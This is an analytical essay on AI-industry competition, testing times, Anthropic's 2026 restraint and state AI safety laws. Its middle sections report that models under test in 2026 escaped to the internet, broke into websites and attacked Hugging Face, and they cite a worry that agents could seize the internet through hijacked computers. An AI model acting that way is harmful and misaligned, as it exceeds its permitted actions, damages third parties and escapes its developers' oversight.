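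Google's response is better documented. After OpenAI opened GPT-3 to developers in 2020, the head of Google's research division urged colleagues to pool their computing power and train one giant model, according to Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a history of OpenAI. Google's leaders agreed only after ChatGPT set off a "code red" over the threat to their business, and they then merged the company's two main AI groups. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023 and had to restrict it after it behaved erratically with users. ChatGPT is by far the most plausible reason for the timing of both companies' moves.

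### Restraint without a lead

A company that holds back a product can delay a race only until someone else releases something similar. Suppose developer A has a chatbot ready in August and developer B will have one in November. If A waits, it delays the race by three months but loses customers to B. If B hears about A's chatbot and launches in October instead, A loses the same customers for a delay of only two months.

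Anthropic was in roughly A's position. It may have delayed the race by some months, which could have been worthwhile, but it could not stop OpenAI from launching. It's hard to say how much funding the decision cost Anthropic. By July 2023 OpenAI had raised over $11 billion and Anthropic $1.45 billion, according to Vox, but OpenAI had a rich backer in Microsoft long before ChatGPT, so much of the gap may have had other causes.

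The decision also could not have started a race to the top, because hardly anyone outside the company knew about it. ChatGPT was widely known, and it threatened rivals' income in a way that a new safety policy does not. Google announced its competing chatbot about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, whereas Google DeepMind took eight months to publish a safety framework after Anthropic published its own.

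Anthropic remained somewhat cautious after ChatGPT. It launched Claude in March 2023 through partners it had chosen "with care", according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude*. One was the question-and-answer site Quora, which offered Claude in its chat app, Poe. Anthropic did not open Claude to the general public until it released Claude 2 that July. The models it held back in 2026, when it was at the frontier, are a better test of what restraint can achieve.

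### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The table lists the models that set a new record on the index between March 2023 and June 2026. Where a company released several record-breaking models on one day, the table includes only the highest-scoring one.

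| Released | Model | Developer | ECI | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 125.8 | 352 |
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.9 | 40 |
| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 127.6 | 34 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.8 | 38 |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.0 | 84 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.6 | 96 |
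| 17 December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 | 98 |
| 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 144.9 | 22 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 | 55 |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 148.0 | 58 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | 61 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.5 | 42 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.4 | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.7 | 56 |
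| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 | 28 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.9 | 49 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.3 | Still leading in June |

GPT-4 led for almost a year. Epoch estimates that the median lead since then has been about seven weeks, which matches the 49-day median of the completed leads in the table.

OpenAI set 12 of the 16 records after GPT-4, and Anthropic and Google set two each. Epoch counts 17 leaders, presumably because it includes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which beat every earlier model but came out on the same day as the slightly stronger GPT-5.3 Codex. There are 22 records if we count every model that beat all those from earlier days, including models released on the same day as a stronger one. OpenAI set 17 of these, Anthropic three and Google two.

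Including Claude Fable 5 would bring the total to 23. ProPakistani reported that Epoch announced it as the new leader in June 2026, with 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160. Epoch recalculates the index as it adds benchmarks, and its later figures put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.29 points.

Many of these margins are too small to mean much. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by about one point, but the uncertainty range for GPT-4's score is 12 points wide. If a new leader had to beat the old one by at least two points, the lead would have changed only ten times after GPT-4. The median lead would have lasted 96 days, about twice as long as under Epoch's method, but GPT-4's own lead would also have grown, to 426 days.

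The Decoder notes that the data could mean either that competition became fiercer or that GPT-4 was so far ahead of its time that rivals needed a year to catch up. The dates fit the second reading at least as well, because the big change is between GPT-4's lead and all later ones. The three leads that began between February and May 2024 were already shorter than six weeks, and leads have not become steadily shorter since.

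### Shorter safety tests

Companies can release models more often without taking more risk if they test each one as thoroughly as before. OpenAI's reported testing times have fallen sharply.

| Model | Reported testing time | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Six months | Financial Times report, April 2025 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | One week for tests of catastrophic risk | Three unnamed insiders; OpenAI's testing team confirmed it |
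| Some models in 2025 | Days, sometimes less than a week | Eight unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times |

GPT-4o is the best-documented case. It was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the framework it had published in December 2023, according to a Washington Post article carried by the Sun Journal. OpenAI's leaders set a launch date in May, and the company invited staff to a launch party before testing had begun. One insider said, "We basically failed at the process."

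A member of the testing team gave a more favourable account. The team had rehearsed for weeks and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with senior executives that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o. The team member considered a week long enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that afterwards the team said, "Let's not do it again."

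OpenAI denied cutting corners and said it would allow more time in future. Eleven months after the launch, the Financial Times reported that testers were getting only days. One tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the tests had also become less thorough and had fewer resources. When a reporter asked about the story, OpenAI pointed to its updated safety framework, which had just introduced its competitor clause.

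These figures are not strictly comparable. The six months for GPT-4 may cover many kinds of testing, while the week for GPT-4o covers only one. Testers also get faster with practice, and a small update to a familiar model may need less checking than a new one. GPT-4o was barely more capable than GPT-4 Turbo on Epoch's index. But by April 2025 the best model scored 21 points higher than GPT-4, so if anything there were more dangerous abilities to test for. The reports cover only OpenAI, so they are weak evidence about how long its rivals spend on testing.

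### Competition, better methods and easier updates

Competition is the usual explanation for the frequent releases and the shorter tests. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) links the cuts to a race towards powerful AI, and City AM names Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of. But companies would also release models more often if they had found quicker ways to improve them.

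AI companies had clearly found better methods. The two largest jumps in the table are o1-mini and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning models, which gained more than six points each. GPT-5 scored 12 points more than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier, and by Epoch's rough estimates it took perhaps a sixth of the computing to train. A company that can get that much improvement from a better method does not have to wait for a much larger training run.

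Updates also became easier. Five of OpenAI's records belong to "pro" models, which are enhanced versions of models it had released the same day or a month or two before. A company can presumably produce one of these much faster than a new model. But pro models don't seem to explain the short leads, because leaving out the five lowers the median lead to 42 days instead of raising it. The median falls because Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5 then set records. The test is incomplete, since models such as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 may be updates too.

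Competition explains the exact release dates better than improvements in training methods do. OpenAI twice lost the lead to Google and regained it after 22 and 23 days. It took 40 and 84 days to overtake the two Anthropic models that had led. When OpenAI beat its own record, it typically did so after about eight weeks. GPT-4o came out the day before a new version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day. With so many releases, some of this must be coincidence, but better training methods don't explain why a company would pick the same day as its rival.

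OpenAI could not have developed a frontier model in the three weeks after Google took the lead. At most, it could have moved up the launch of one that was nearly finished. So better methods probably account for most of the progress between models, while competition affects when a company releases them. Safety testing happens in the final period before release, so even slight competitive pressure to launch sooner could cut testing time considerably.

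### The charge that Anthropic sped up the race

Some people in the AI safety community think Anthropic's founders did much to cause the race they warn about. These critics point first to Amodei's work at OpenAI, where he helped lead the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2020, he and three other future founders of Anthropic published a paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as they get larger and are trained with more data and computing power. The paper gave competitors a reason to build bigger models.

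Hao reports that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer at once, while some of his colleagues wanted to enlarge the models gradually. He argued that OpenAI should build larger models as fast as possible without releasing them immediately, so that it would have time to make them safe before others caught up. But OpenAI opened GPT-3 to developers in June 2020, and DeepMind then put more resources into language models.

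Hao's research suggests that Amodei and his colleagues were wrong to expect someone else to build such models soon if they did not. She found that even in Silicon Valley, no other company or investor committed unlimited money to scaling until after ChatGPT. This is good evidence that OpenAI brought the race forward, perhaps by years, and that some of Anthropic's founders were important to that. It is weaker evidence that the race would never have happened without OpenAI, since Google had invented the underlying technology.

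Even their safety research may have contributed to the faster pace. In 2017 Amodei, Paul Christiano and others published a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of which behaviour is better. Amodei wanted stronger language models partly to try this method on them. The method later helped make chatbots polite and useful enough to sell. Defenders can fairly reply that any company selling a chatbot would have needed something similar.

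It is harder to measure how much Anthropic as a company has sped up releases. Without Anthropic's models, GPT-4's lead in Epoch's data would have lasted 392 days instead of 352. The median lead after that would still be 49 days, because Meta's Llama 3.1 and an update of GPT-4o would have set records in the summer of 2024. This suggests a small effect, but it assumes OpenAI and Google would have released their models on the same dates without Anthropic. Critics think competition from Anthropic made them hurry.

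Some critics also said Anthropic broke its word when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, because its staff had assured them in its early years that it would not advance the frontier. The evidence for this is second-hand. In an online discussion, one person with long ties to the AI safety community said they had almost never heard of such an assurance before Claude 3. Another replied that an Anthropic employee had described it as widespread in 2022, but the first person disputed that account of the conversation. In March 2023, Anthropic wrote publicly that it had begun deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This explained a past decision but was not a promise about later models.

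Anthropic's main reply to the charge is that safety researchers need frontier models to experiment on. In 2023 it also told Vox that its legal structure would limit commercial pressure. As a public benefit corporation, it has some protection from shareholders who want maximum profit, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust would eventually elect three of its five directors. But at the time, a leaked pitch deck showed Anthropic seeking up to $5 billion for models that "could begin to automate large portions of the economy".

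Amodei's account of 2022 rebuts part of the charge, since a company that cared only about winning would probably have released Claude first. But his reason for waiting was that a powerful new model can push rivals to hurry. By the same reasoning, Claude 3 Opus and the frontier models that followed it also put pressure on rivals.

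## Costly restraint in 2026 and how rivals responded

In 2026 Anthropic kept its strongest models from most customers for four months, lost the Pentagon as a customer, and postponed training its next model. These costly decisions are a better test of the race to the top than policies or research papers.

### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February but did not make any generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, it offered them only to a limited set of partners for defensive work. In the reply to Calvin that thezvi reprinted, Amodei wrote that releasing the model to everyone would have been "much more economically rational". He believes the delay gave many companies time to secure their systems before models this good at hacking became widely available.

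Rivals kept advancing in the meantime, with OpenAI setting new records on Epoch's index in March and April. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it only roughly matched OpenAI's best model. That fits Amodei's claim that Anthropic gave up much of its lead. But the index measures general ability, and Anthropic was worried about hacking in particular, where Mythos may have stayed further ahead.

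OpenAI and Google limited access to later models. Axios reported in September that OpenAI would restrict the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of that month, and it was still being evaluated when thezvi reviewed Anthropic's prospectus in the autumn. Both companies may have been copying the Mythos release.

They also had other reasons. OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached the highest level of cyber risk in its own framework, so it needed stronger safeguards whatever Anthropic had done. By August, the White House was also planning to vet frontier models before wide release, according to *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026). A company that expects the government to inspect its model has good reason to start with a small release. Anthropic's decision in February is easier to call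 voluntary, since Amodei says that even in June, letting the government block a release was at or beyond the edge of acceptable political opinion.

### The Pentagon dispute

In February, Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Axios reported that the department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Amodei later wrote that the company's public stance could have seriously damaged its future.

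Anthropic was objecting to two uses of Claude, not to military work in general, since the department had already been using Claude. People who think AI companies should not supply armed forces at all have little reason to see Anthropic as a model of restraint here.

Within hours, OpenAI made its own agreement to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's safety concerns, but Axios notes that critics think the agreement leaves wide scope for military use, including surveillance of US citizens. The deal made it easier for the department to punish Anthropic. If OpenAI had held out for the same limits as Anthropic, the department would have had one fewer alternative supplier and more reason to compromise.

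Consumers did reward Anthropic, whose app rose to the top of Apple's download charts over the following days. The race to the top relies on such rewards, but this one came too late to influence OpenAI's decision. A company considering a similar refusal now would have to weigh a surge in downloads against losing a very large customer that can also damage its other business.

### The summer incidents and the first pauses

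From July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all reported that models under test had done things their developers had not planned or had prohibited. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that some of the models reached the internet and broke into websites, so far without significant consequences. In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

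By mid-August, Siegler was comparing the frontier to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He noted that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. The table lists the main acts of restraint in 2026 that delayed or stopped work on models.

| When | Company | What it held back | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos-class models | Its own models had become much better at hacking |
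| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run | The Hugging Face attack |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and its riskier training environments, for several weeks | The Hugging Face attack and break-ins by Claude |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Further incidents, and Amodei's first essay on slowing down |
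| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests |
| November to January | Anthropic | Early training of its next model, for at least six weeks | No incident, by its own account |

OpenAI's August pause came nearly four weeks before Amodei called for a slowdown, so his call cannot have caused it. OpenAI had just found that its own agents had attacked another company, which is a more obvious reason to stop and check than the precedent Mythos might have set.

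### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry had to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He cited the Hugging Face attack and the fact that AI was speeding up its own development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents with similar flaws but greater abilities could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

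Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently or deceive people well enough for researchers to study the problem. He compared studying it in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show many of the failures researchers want to prevent, so he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk.

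Amodei proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed on its own only to admitting evaluators. Amodei said the agreement among companies needed the whole industry and, for some kinds of coordination, government support to get around legal obstacles.

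The idea predated Amodei's essay, which links to an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Siegler was already discussing the phrase in August. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi describes the letter as asking the industry to prepare for a possible slowdown, and says the Hugging Face attack had left many people far more alarmed. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a standards body to test frontier models.

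Still, Amodei's essay clearly prompted his rivals to speak. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman, Musk and Hassabis were among those who backed Amodei. But endorsing a slowdown that depends on everyone else joining requires little sacrifice. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the companies could in theory have slowed down at any time.

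Anthropic also stood to gain from a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal. A slowdown that held every company in place would have kept Anthropic ahead. The proposal is therefore weaker evidence of sacrifice, though this does not make it wrong.

### What OpenAI gave up

OpenAI sacrificed more later in September than it had with its endorsement. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it later said came at a "real competitive cost". KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI then halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns.

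Withholding a nearly finished model was a loss for OpenAI, and it would be strong evidence for a race to the top if Anthropic's example had caused it. That is possible, since the decision came 16 days after Amodei's essay. But the Los Angeles Times reported that the model had done badly in safety evaluations, and OpenAI had spent the summer explaining what its earlier models had done. Releasing another model it could not control would have been reckless even for a company that cared only about its business. Amodei's essay may have made the decision easier by reducing the fear that Anthropic would be praised for caution while OpenAI was blamed for its incidents, but there is no direct evidence of this.

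Anthropic, which had called for a slowdown, released a new flagship model, Claude Opus 5.5, in late September, ten days after Amodei's essay. Its main rival was withholding a model at the time. In *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, Saini and Wang describe the release as an attempt to keep pace with GPT-6 Astra. Amodei acknowledges in his second essay that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

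The two companies also differed on whether to go public in 2026. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not, citing AI safety. He called even a 10% risk of human extinction from AI by the end of the decade "unacceptable". Anthropic went public in November and raised about $81 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering. OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive for waiting, since Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that OpenAI planned to see how the market received Anthropic first.

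### What Anthropic told investors

Slowing down alone is expensive. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus, made public on 26 October, that its precautions could leave its models improving more slowly than those of rivals "that do not adopt similar constraints". More than 80% of its revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. At that rate, a four-month delay like the one for Mythos would take up most of the period in which a model brings in most of its revenue.

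Anthropic had also committed to spending at least $417 billion on renting chips and servers, however its business performs. In an earlier draft of its prospectus, the company said it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. But it also warned in the prospectus that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

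These warnings only partly indicate what Anthropic will do, because companies routinely list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic also has more freedom to accept losses than most listed companies. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Its founders collectively hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside shareholders cannot easily outvote them if they want to give up revenue for safety.

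As thezvi notes, the prospectus treats slowing down mostly as a job for the whole industry. But it also discloses that the company had recently chosen to delay training a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft.

### The six-week delay

Amodei gave more detail about this delay on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The company had moved the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment before it trained the next generation. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if progress by January was not satisfactory.

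A six-week delay matters in this industry because, according to Amodei, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is nine weeks ahead and waits six while its rivals carry on, its lead falls to three. Anthropic's actual loss is probably smaller, because it continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei admits will make up some of the time. Anthropic had also moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and was moving over 100 more, according to Daily Sabah. These moves could slow its progress for longer than the delay.

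Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when training starts. It accepts that the company probably did delay something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But it notes that Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule, including new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before the shares went on sale. The share price rose about 7% on the morning of Amodei's announcement, but index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

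METR's embedded team may be able to check the delay from inside Anthropic, but rivals can't, which weakens the delay's effect as an example. A few hours after Amodei's essay came out, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how far AI can surpass people. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards.

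OpenAI proposed to set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. OpenAI promised to publish its own figures, a small but real sacrifice because they are commercially sensitive. Amodei welcomed this as a step towards a common measure. However, Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had presented the idea on 22 November, so OpenAI was not simply answering Amodei's essay. Pachocki also admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, and outsiders cannot verify figures that come from OpenAI's internal code.

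The other replies that day were less concrete. Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation". Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, describes no reply that included a delay like Anthropic's. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, still no new law required such a delay.

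Employees may have had more influence than rivals. Axios had reported shortly before that many people at both OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of this in his essay. Both companies depend on these people to build their models, so each had a reason to slow down even if the other did not.

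## Influence on state laws and the European code of practice

By July 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier AI, and the EU had a code of practice. Anthropic eventually supported all four, but where its influence on the wording is clearest, it made the rules less demanding.

### SB 1047 and Anthropic's amendments

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024, with backing from advocacy groups such as the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to adopt a "safety and security protocol", a document much like Anthropic's RSP. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published such policies at the time, so Anthropic probably had some influence on the bill before lobbying on it.

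SB 1047 also went well beyond what companies were doing voluntarily. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance on developers' safety protocols. The state could have sued a developer for inadequate precautions before any harm occurred, and the bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely.

In a letter to the legislature on 23 July, Anthropic (2024) said it would not support this version of the bill. It wanted companies to choose their own precautions and, if a catastrophe happened, courts to consider how good those precautions were. Anthropic had found its own RSP ambiguous in use, and thought a state agency with no experience of building frontier models could easily require the wrong things. It expected liability to give companies a reason to find out what worked. Anthropic argued that a developer can in principle train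 an AI model to refuse to help a terrorist plan an attack, whereas a laptop maker is not responsible for an attack planned on its laptop because it cannot prevent it.

The table tracks six of Anthropic's requests. The second column is based on the assessment that Anthropic (2024) sent to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August. The third is based on *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that succeeded SB 1047.

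| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but another agency took over some of its powers | No agency sets safety standards |
| Limit enforcement before any harm to publication, honesty and imminent catastrophes | Narrowed, but the attorney general could still seek court orders | Fines for failing to publish, report incidents or follow one's own framework |
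| Make liability for a catastrophe depend partly on the quality of the protocol | Adopted | No such liability |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident | Not adopted | Adopted |
| Exclude contractors from whistleblower protection | Not adopted | Adopted |
| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | Not adopted | No such checks |

Wiener acknowledged that the August amendments took account of Anthropic's concerns, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). The amendments left the state with less power over AI companies, as Zeff (2024) noted in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*. Amodei told Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original bill and what Anthropic had proposed. He thought its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain.

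Anthropic's support was lukewarm, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill outright. In a letter sent the same day as Amodei's, OpenAI argued that regulating frontier AI was a job for the federal government. xAI's Elon Musk supported the bill, but he had been calling for AI regulation for years. There is no sign that Anthropic's stance changed any rival's position.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in risky settings. Anthropic had supported the focus on large models, and its amendments did not address this objection. SB 1047 would therefore have been stricter without Anthropic's involvement, but it would probably still have failed. It might not have reached the governor. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) still saw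 "substantial problems" in the bill after the amendments, and they would presumably have fought the original harder.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose a better approach. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the group. Their June 2025 report favoured disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. Wiener put much of this into SB 53. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, including Encode, where Nathan Calvin works.

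The law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but the main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning the risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All developers covered by the law must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

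In early September 2025, lawmakers dropped from the bill a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers. The committee's analysis describes these changes as concessions to opponents. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and another trade group were still asking for more concessions.

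Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last of these amendments, and KQED reported that it was the first large AI company to do so. In his reply to Calvin, which thezvi reprinted, Amodei said Anthropic had argued for a stronger version and was "not the limiting factor". The public evidence for this is mixed. Anthropic's (2025) endorsement asked for more detail about companies' tests and for regulators to be able to update the rules, a power lawmakers had just removed from the bill. It did not ask for the audits or the larger fines to be restored, though Anthropic may have done so in private.

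Anthropic had also published its own proposal for a transparency law that summer. *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS's comparison of nine bills, codes and proposals, found that only Anthropic's lacked measures to protect models from theft. SB 53 requires companies to describe such measures, so on this point the law is stronger than Anthropic's public proposal.

The parts of SB 53 that best match Anthropic's earlier requests all reduce the burden on companies. They include the 15-day limit, the exclusion of contractors, and an exemption for lawful activities of the federal government, which is similar to the exemption for military and intelligence work that Anthropic requested in 2024. These details are specific enough to suggest that Anthropic's letter had some influence on SB 53, although other companies may have wanted the same things.

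SB 53 would probably have become law without Anthropic's support. The state Senate had passed an earlier version 37–0, and the bill followed the advice of the governor's own experts. According to AiNews, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had opposed SB 1047, gave the bill a realistic chance in August, before Anthropic endorsed it. Anthropic took a political risk by supporting the bill, and its support may have reassured Newsom that a company bound by the law could accept it. That reassurance was useful after his veto the previous year. OpenAI did not endorse the bill and had asked Newsom in August to let companies satisfy California's rules by complying with federal or European ones.

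### How a promise became a duty

SB 53's requirement on capability thresholds traces back to the first RSP, through OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks and the Seoul commitments. The law requires large developers to describe how they define and assess these thresholds, which can be "multiple-tiered", as they were in the early frameworks. Senator Wiener's office said the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments".

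Since 1 January 2026, California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking a commitment in its own framework, such as a promise to test every new model for help with biological weapons. In 2025, the worst a developer could expect for skipping that test was bad publicity. Falsely claiming to have run the test is now a further violation. But the developer can still lawfully remove the test from its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

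Lawmakers left out the most demanding part of the voluntary frameworks, the commitments to halt deployment or development that METR looks for. SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, but not to promise to stop if the safeguards are inadequate.

### Rules that companies write for themselves

Anthropic had warned about the main weakness of this approach in its August 2024 letter to Newsom. If the law required only transparency, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval, so Anthropic wanted liability as well. SB 53 added fines for companies that break their own rules, but it did not make weak rules riskier to adopt.

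Critics now use Anthropic itself as the example. On 19 December 2025 it became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduced a Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic did not submit the RSP, which would remain a separate, voluntary policy that could go beyond the law or differ from it.

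In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher calls Anthropic's new framework "significantly thinner" than the RSP. It sorts risks into tiers but does not bind the company to particular safeguards at each tier. Anthropic is therefore legally bound by the framework's vague promises but not by the RSP's detailed ones. Gallagher thinks the framework is so easy to follow that an auditor would probably find Anthropic had complied with it. The article draws on the work of The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises.

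The law gives companies an incentive to write frameworks that promise little. A company that promises ten safety tests and runs nine has broken the law, while one that promises two and runs both has complied, despite doing far less testing. The first company's lawyers will tell it to promise less next time. Keeping a second, voluntary policy lets it keep stating its higher ambitions without legal risk, which is presumably the flexibility Amodei had in mind when he defended the arrangement to Calvin. That is a reasonable defence of having two documents, but it doesn't explain why the binding one had to be so weak.

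In December, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not abandon their commitments "quietly later". Anthropic publicly dropped its pause commitment in February, but the law did not apply because that commitment was in the RSP, a voluntary document. Even if the RSP had been Anthropic's legal framework, the company could have made the same change by publishing its reasons.

The fines are also small relative to Anthropic's revenue, which was approaching $20 billion a year when Gallagher wrote in spring 2026. At that rate, the company took in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Gallagher worries that if the most safety-conscious company responds to a law by committing to as little as possible, the others will do the same. Anthropic's example would then lower standards across the industry.

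Ball sees the lack of prescribed standards as a strength, since the technology changes too fast for legislators to write good ones. Gallagher partly agrees, but points out that someone other than legislators or the companies themselves could write the standards. In the United States, an independent board of experts, supervised by a federal regulator, writes the accounting rules that auditors check companies against.

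### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. The RAISE Act was tougher in two ways. It would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed a catastrophic risk, according to Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025). This was close to a legal version of the pause commitment. The act also allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations.

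Anthropic did not support New York's RAISE Act at that stage. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, wrote that some of the bill's key definitions were "overly broad/unclear", as quoted in the Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*. He also warned that smaller companies could face multi-million-dollar fines for minor technical violations. Alex Bores, who wrote the bill with State Senator Andrew Gounardes, called parts of Clark's criticism misleading and complained that lobbyists were portraying the bill as a burden on start-ups. Industry opposition was well funded, with one campaign group spending at least $300,000 against AI regulation in New York that year, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

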